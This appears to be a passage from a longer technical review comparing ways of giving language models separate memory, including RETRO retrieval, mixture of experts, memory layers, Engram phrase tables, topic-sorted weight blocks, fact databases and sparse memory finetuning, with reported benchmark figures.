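Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, trained a network to use passages retrieved from a database. Their system, RETRO, divides a text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches the database for similar passages and retrieves each one with the 64 tokens that followed it. Extra attention layers let the network use these passages while it writes the next chunk. The network learns to use the passages by gradient descent, but adding a text to the database takes no training.

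With a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, RETRO predicted text about as well as a plain network with ten times as many weights. This held for networks of about 150 million to 7 billion weights. Some of the gain came from copying, since parts of the test text were also in the database, but Borgeaud and colleagues also found a gain on passages with little overlap.

With its lookup switched off, RETRO did only slightly worse than a plain network of the same size, so it had learned to write without the database. The database was an efficient way to give it more knowledge and let it use new texts immediately.

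### Weights that are mostly idle

Other designs keep the memory in weights and train everything by gradient descent. The most common is the mixture of experts, which many of the largest models use. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The network can therefore have many weights but use only a small share of them, called the active weights, on each token.

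*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared mixture-of-experts networks with plain ones on recall and reasoning. In the recall task, the networks learned a phone book of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The largest phone book that a network could recall with 90% accuracy depended on its total number of weights, regardless of how many were active. One network with 42 million active weights did better than a plain network ten times that size. In the reasoning task, the networks had to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar diagram of 50 linked points. Accuracy on this task depended on the number of active weights, and adding experts hardly helped.

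They also proved one-layer versions of both results. A plain network needs about *n* weights to attach arbitrary labels to *n* inputs of *m* numbers each. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a mixture of experts needs about √(*nm*) active weights. If *n* is a million and *m* is 100, that is 10,000 instead of a million. But if the experts are too narrow, no number of them can solve a certain path-finding problem that a somewhat wider plain network can.

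Models trained on 65 billion tokens of real text followed the same pattern. Scores on factual questions depended on total weights, while scores on maths and common sense depended more on active weights. Recall needs weights that can stay inactive until the right name appears, whereas reasoning seems to need weights that are active on every token. This is a reason to arrange the weights differently, but it doesn't require another learning rule.

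Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three feed-forward blocks in a transformer with a table of a million or more entries. Each entry has a key and a value, both lists of numbers that gradient descent adjusts. For each token, this memory layer finds the keys most similar to the network's current activity and returns a weighted average of their values.

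The table compares networks that share a 1.3-billion-weight design and need almost the same amount of computation. The first test consists of factual questions, and the second involves choosing which of two ways to do an everyday task makes sense.

| Network | Total weights | Factual questions right | Everyday tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.3 billion | 7.8% | 72.7% |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1% | 73.7% |
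| Memory layers | 3.4 billion | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| Much larger memory layers | 139 billion | 20.8% | 77.3% |

At equal size and computation, the memory beat the experts mainly on facts. But Llama 2, a plain network with 7 billion weights, got 25.1% of the factual questions right. It had trained on twice as much text and needed ten times the computation, yet it had only a twentieth of the weights of the largest memory network. So the memory saved computation but took more weights to store facts than the plain network did.

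When Berges and colleagues added 64 billion weights of memory to an 8-billion-weight model, its score on one set of factual questions rose from 63.6 to 68.2. One coding score rose by two points and another fell by two.

### A table of short phrases

DeepSeek's Engram (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*) has the simplest lookup. At each position, a fixed formula turns the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers in large tables. The network fetches those rows, whose values it learned by gradient descent, and adds them to its internal activity. A gate between 0 and 1 controls how much gets through, depending on how well the rows fit the context. In the paper's examples, the gate opens at the end of stock phrases, such as at "Great" in "Alexander the Great".

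An ordinary transformer has to build up the meaning of such phrases over several layers. In one published example, a network's activity at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented the country in the first two layers, a royal title by the fourth, and Diana herself only at the sixth. A table can supply the phrase's meaning in one step.

The comparison was unusually fair because both models had 26.7 billion weights, used 3.8 billion of them per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One was a pure mixture of experts, and the other used 5.7 billion of its weights for the tables instead of for experts.

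| Kind of task | Pure mixture of experts | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Questions on mostly obscure subjects (PopQA) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 37.8% | 40.8% |

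The first two rows show the smallest gains, but they should show the biggest if the memory helped by storing facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that the tables take over routine work from the lower layers, which leaves more of the network for reasoning. Activity in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled activity in about layer 12 of the other model.

Yet the trained model relied on the tables for facts. With the tables switched off, it kept 29–44% of its scores on factual tests and 81–93% on reading comprehension. The tables weren't necessary for learning most of these facts, however, since the pure mixture of experts recalled nearly as many without them. Smaller models did best when the tables held 20–25% of the weights that are idle on any one token. Giving the tables much more made the models worse, so lookup could not replace computation.

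Later findings from 2026 differ on how much the tables matter. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a similar memory that the trained models barely used. The gates were no more than 0.014 open, and the memory changed the network's activity by less than 1%. The released models omit this memory. One reason the report gives is that the lowest layers of these models already combine neighbouring tokens before the first lookup.

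*Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) replaced the whole table with random numbers that training could not change. The pictures got only slightly worse, from 2.43 to 2.53 on a standard measure where lower is better, so most of the benefit came from the extra route through the network rather than anything stored in the table. A random row may still help because it labels a sequence, and the rest of the network can learn to use the label.

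For text, the contents seem to matter more. *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) found that a small model could benefit from a table that a larger one had learned, whereas a table indexed by single tokens did not help despite its extra weights. *Lngram* (2026) also got its best results by combining runs of two and three tokens. *Memory Grafting* (2026) gave a model with 0.92 billion trainable weights a fixed phrase memory of about 12 billion weights, prepared in advance. The model predicted text better than one with ordinary Engram tables. All these memories hold phrases of a few tokens, far shorter than the text of a play.

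### Keeping rare facts out of the main network

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) built a memory divided by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 broad groups, divided each into 16 smaller groups, and repeated this twice more. Each group has its own block of weights. For each document or question, the program fetches the blocks for its groups and attaches them to a small main network. Gradient descent changes a block only when the network trains on related text, so other text can't overwrite what the block has learned. Memorisation sinks protect details in much the same way, but they were designed to be switched off.

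In one test, models had to give the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. On the 20% of elements that appear least often in the training text, a plain model with 1.4 billion weights was right 17% of the time. Adding fetched blocks of weights, which made the model about a tenth larger, raised this to 83%. The full set of blocks held 21 billion weights.

As a control, Pouransari and colleagues trained a single block of the same size that the model used for every question. On tests of specific knowledge, the model scored 54.9% with fetched blocks and 51.3% with the single block. On tests that need only common knowledge, it scored 64.5% and 64.4%. The separate memory improved recall of rare facts but had no measurable effect on the common-knowledge tests, so at this scale the facts were not crowding out general abilities.

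The memory wasn't needed for the atomic numbers either. Llama 3.2 1B, a plain model with fewer weights and far more training text, got 96.6% of them right. Adding a memory did not change that score.

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) stored facts in a database instead of in the model's weights. A helper model went through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and turned facts such as Napoleon's date of birth into 54.6 million database entries. It also inserted a lookup into the text wherever such a fact came up. During training, the tokens supplied by the database did not count towards the loss, so gradient descent did not push the model to memorize them. The trained model writes its own lookups, and a program fills in the answers from the database.

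The version with 382 million weights wrote more accurate biographies than a plain model of the same size trained on the same text. Its share of correct facts, with a penalty for short answers, was 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for the plain model and 34.0% for Llama 2, which has 7 billion weights. It also completed 58.1% of factual statements correctly, compared with 52.0% for the plain model. The two scored about the same on language understanding. The plain model had to fit all its facts into its weights, while the other also had a database, so this is again a gain in capacity.

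A separate memory's clearer advantage is that it is easier to edit. Deleting an entry removes the fact at once without affecting the network's other abilities, whereas methods that remove facts from weights tend to damage related facts. Apple's design allows something similar. When the researchers blocked the most relevant sixteenth of the memory, a model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%.

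### Adding facts to a finished model

A separate memory may matter most for facts that arrive after training, when a network faces the lion problem of complementary learning systems. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tested this on a model with memory layers. For each new fact, it updated only the memory entries that the model used heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text.

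The model then lost 11% of its score on older questions. Updating all the weights to learn the same facts equally well lowered that score by 89%. LoRA, a common method that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small add-on to the weights, lowered it by 71%. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports similar results after adding memory layers to models originally trained without them.

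These are the largest effects of any separate store described here, and gradient descent did all the learning. Restricting which weights could change protected the old knowledge. Mixing old text into the training data would also protect it, as training with planted passages showed, but that requires training on the old text again.

### Memory that lasts for one text

Khandelwal and colleagues tried adding a second list, which stored the text the network was currently reading. Perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, fell only from 18.7 to 18.3, probably because a transformer can already copy from its prompt through attention.

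Older recurrent networks lack attention, so they have to carry all earlier information forward in their internal activity. *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge* tested whether a separate memory helps such networks use names they have never seen. Each network was given a short story about a coffee shop, with lines such as "sit alice bob" and "poet_performs chris", and then had to output the name of the person who filled a role, such as the poet. The order of events varied, so the poet's name could appear at different points in the story.

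The study compared four networks. The first was a plain recurrent network, and the second was an LSTM, which has gates that control what it keeps. The third, Fast Weights, has an extra set of connections that change by a Hebbian rule as it reads. The fourth, a Differentiable Neural Computer, learns by gradient descent to write to and read from an external table.

When every training story used newly invented names, only the two networks with an added memory learned to answer all six kinds of question. The plain network answered no kind reliably, and the LSTM could name only the main character, who always came first. Even an LSTM with 2,500 units, which matches the number of values in the Fast Weights memory, got no more than 30% of the answers right.

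The researchers could also read the names out of the added memories until the end of the story, while most of them had faded from the networks' ordinary activity. These recurrent networks therefore needed a separate memory for the task, but not a second learning rule, since the external table worked without a Hebbian rule. A transformer might need neither, since the one that Lake and Baroni trained on changing miniature languages worked out the meanings of new words from its input using attention alone.

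The memory worked only with the right training. When the training stories used only six names for each role, all four networks scored 0% on new names because they always answered with a name from training.
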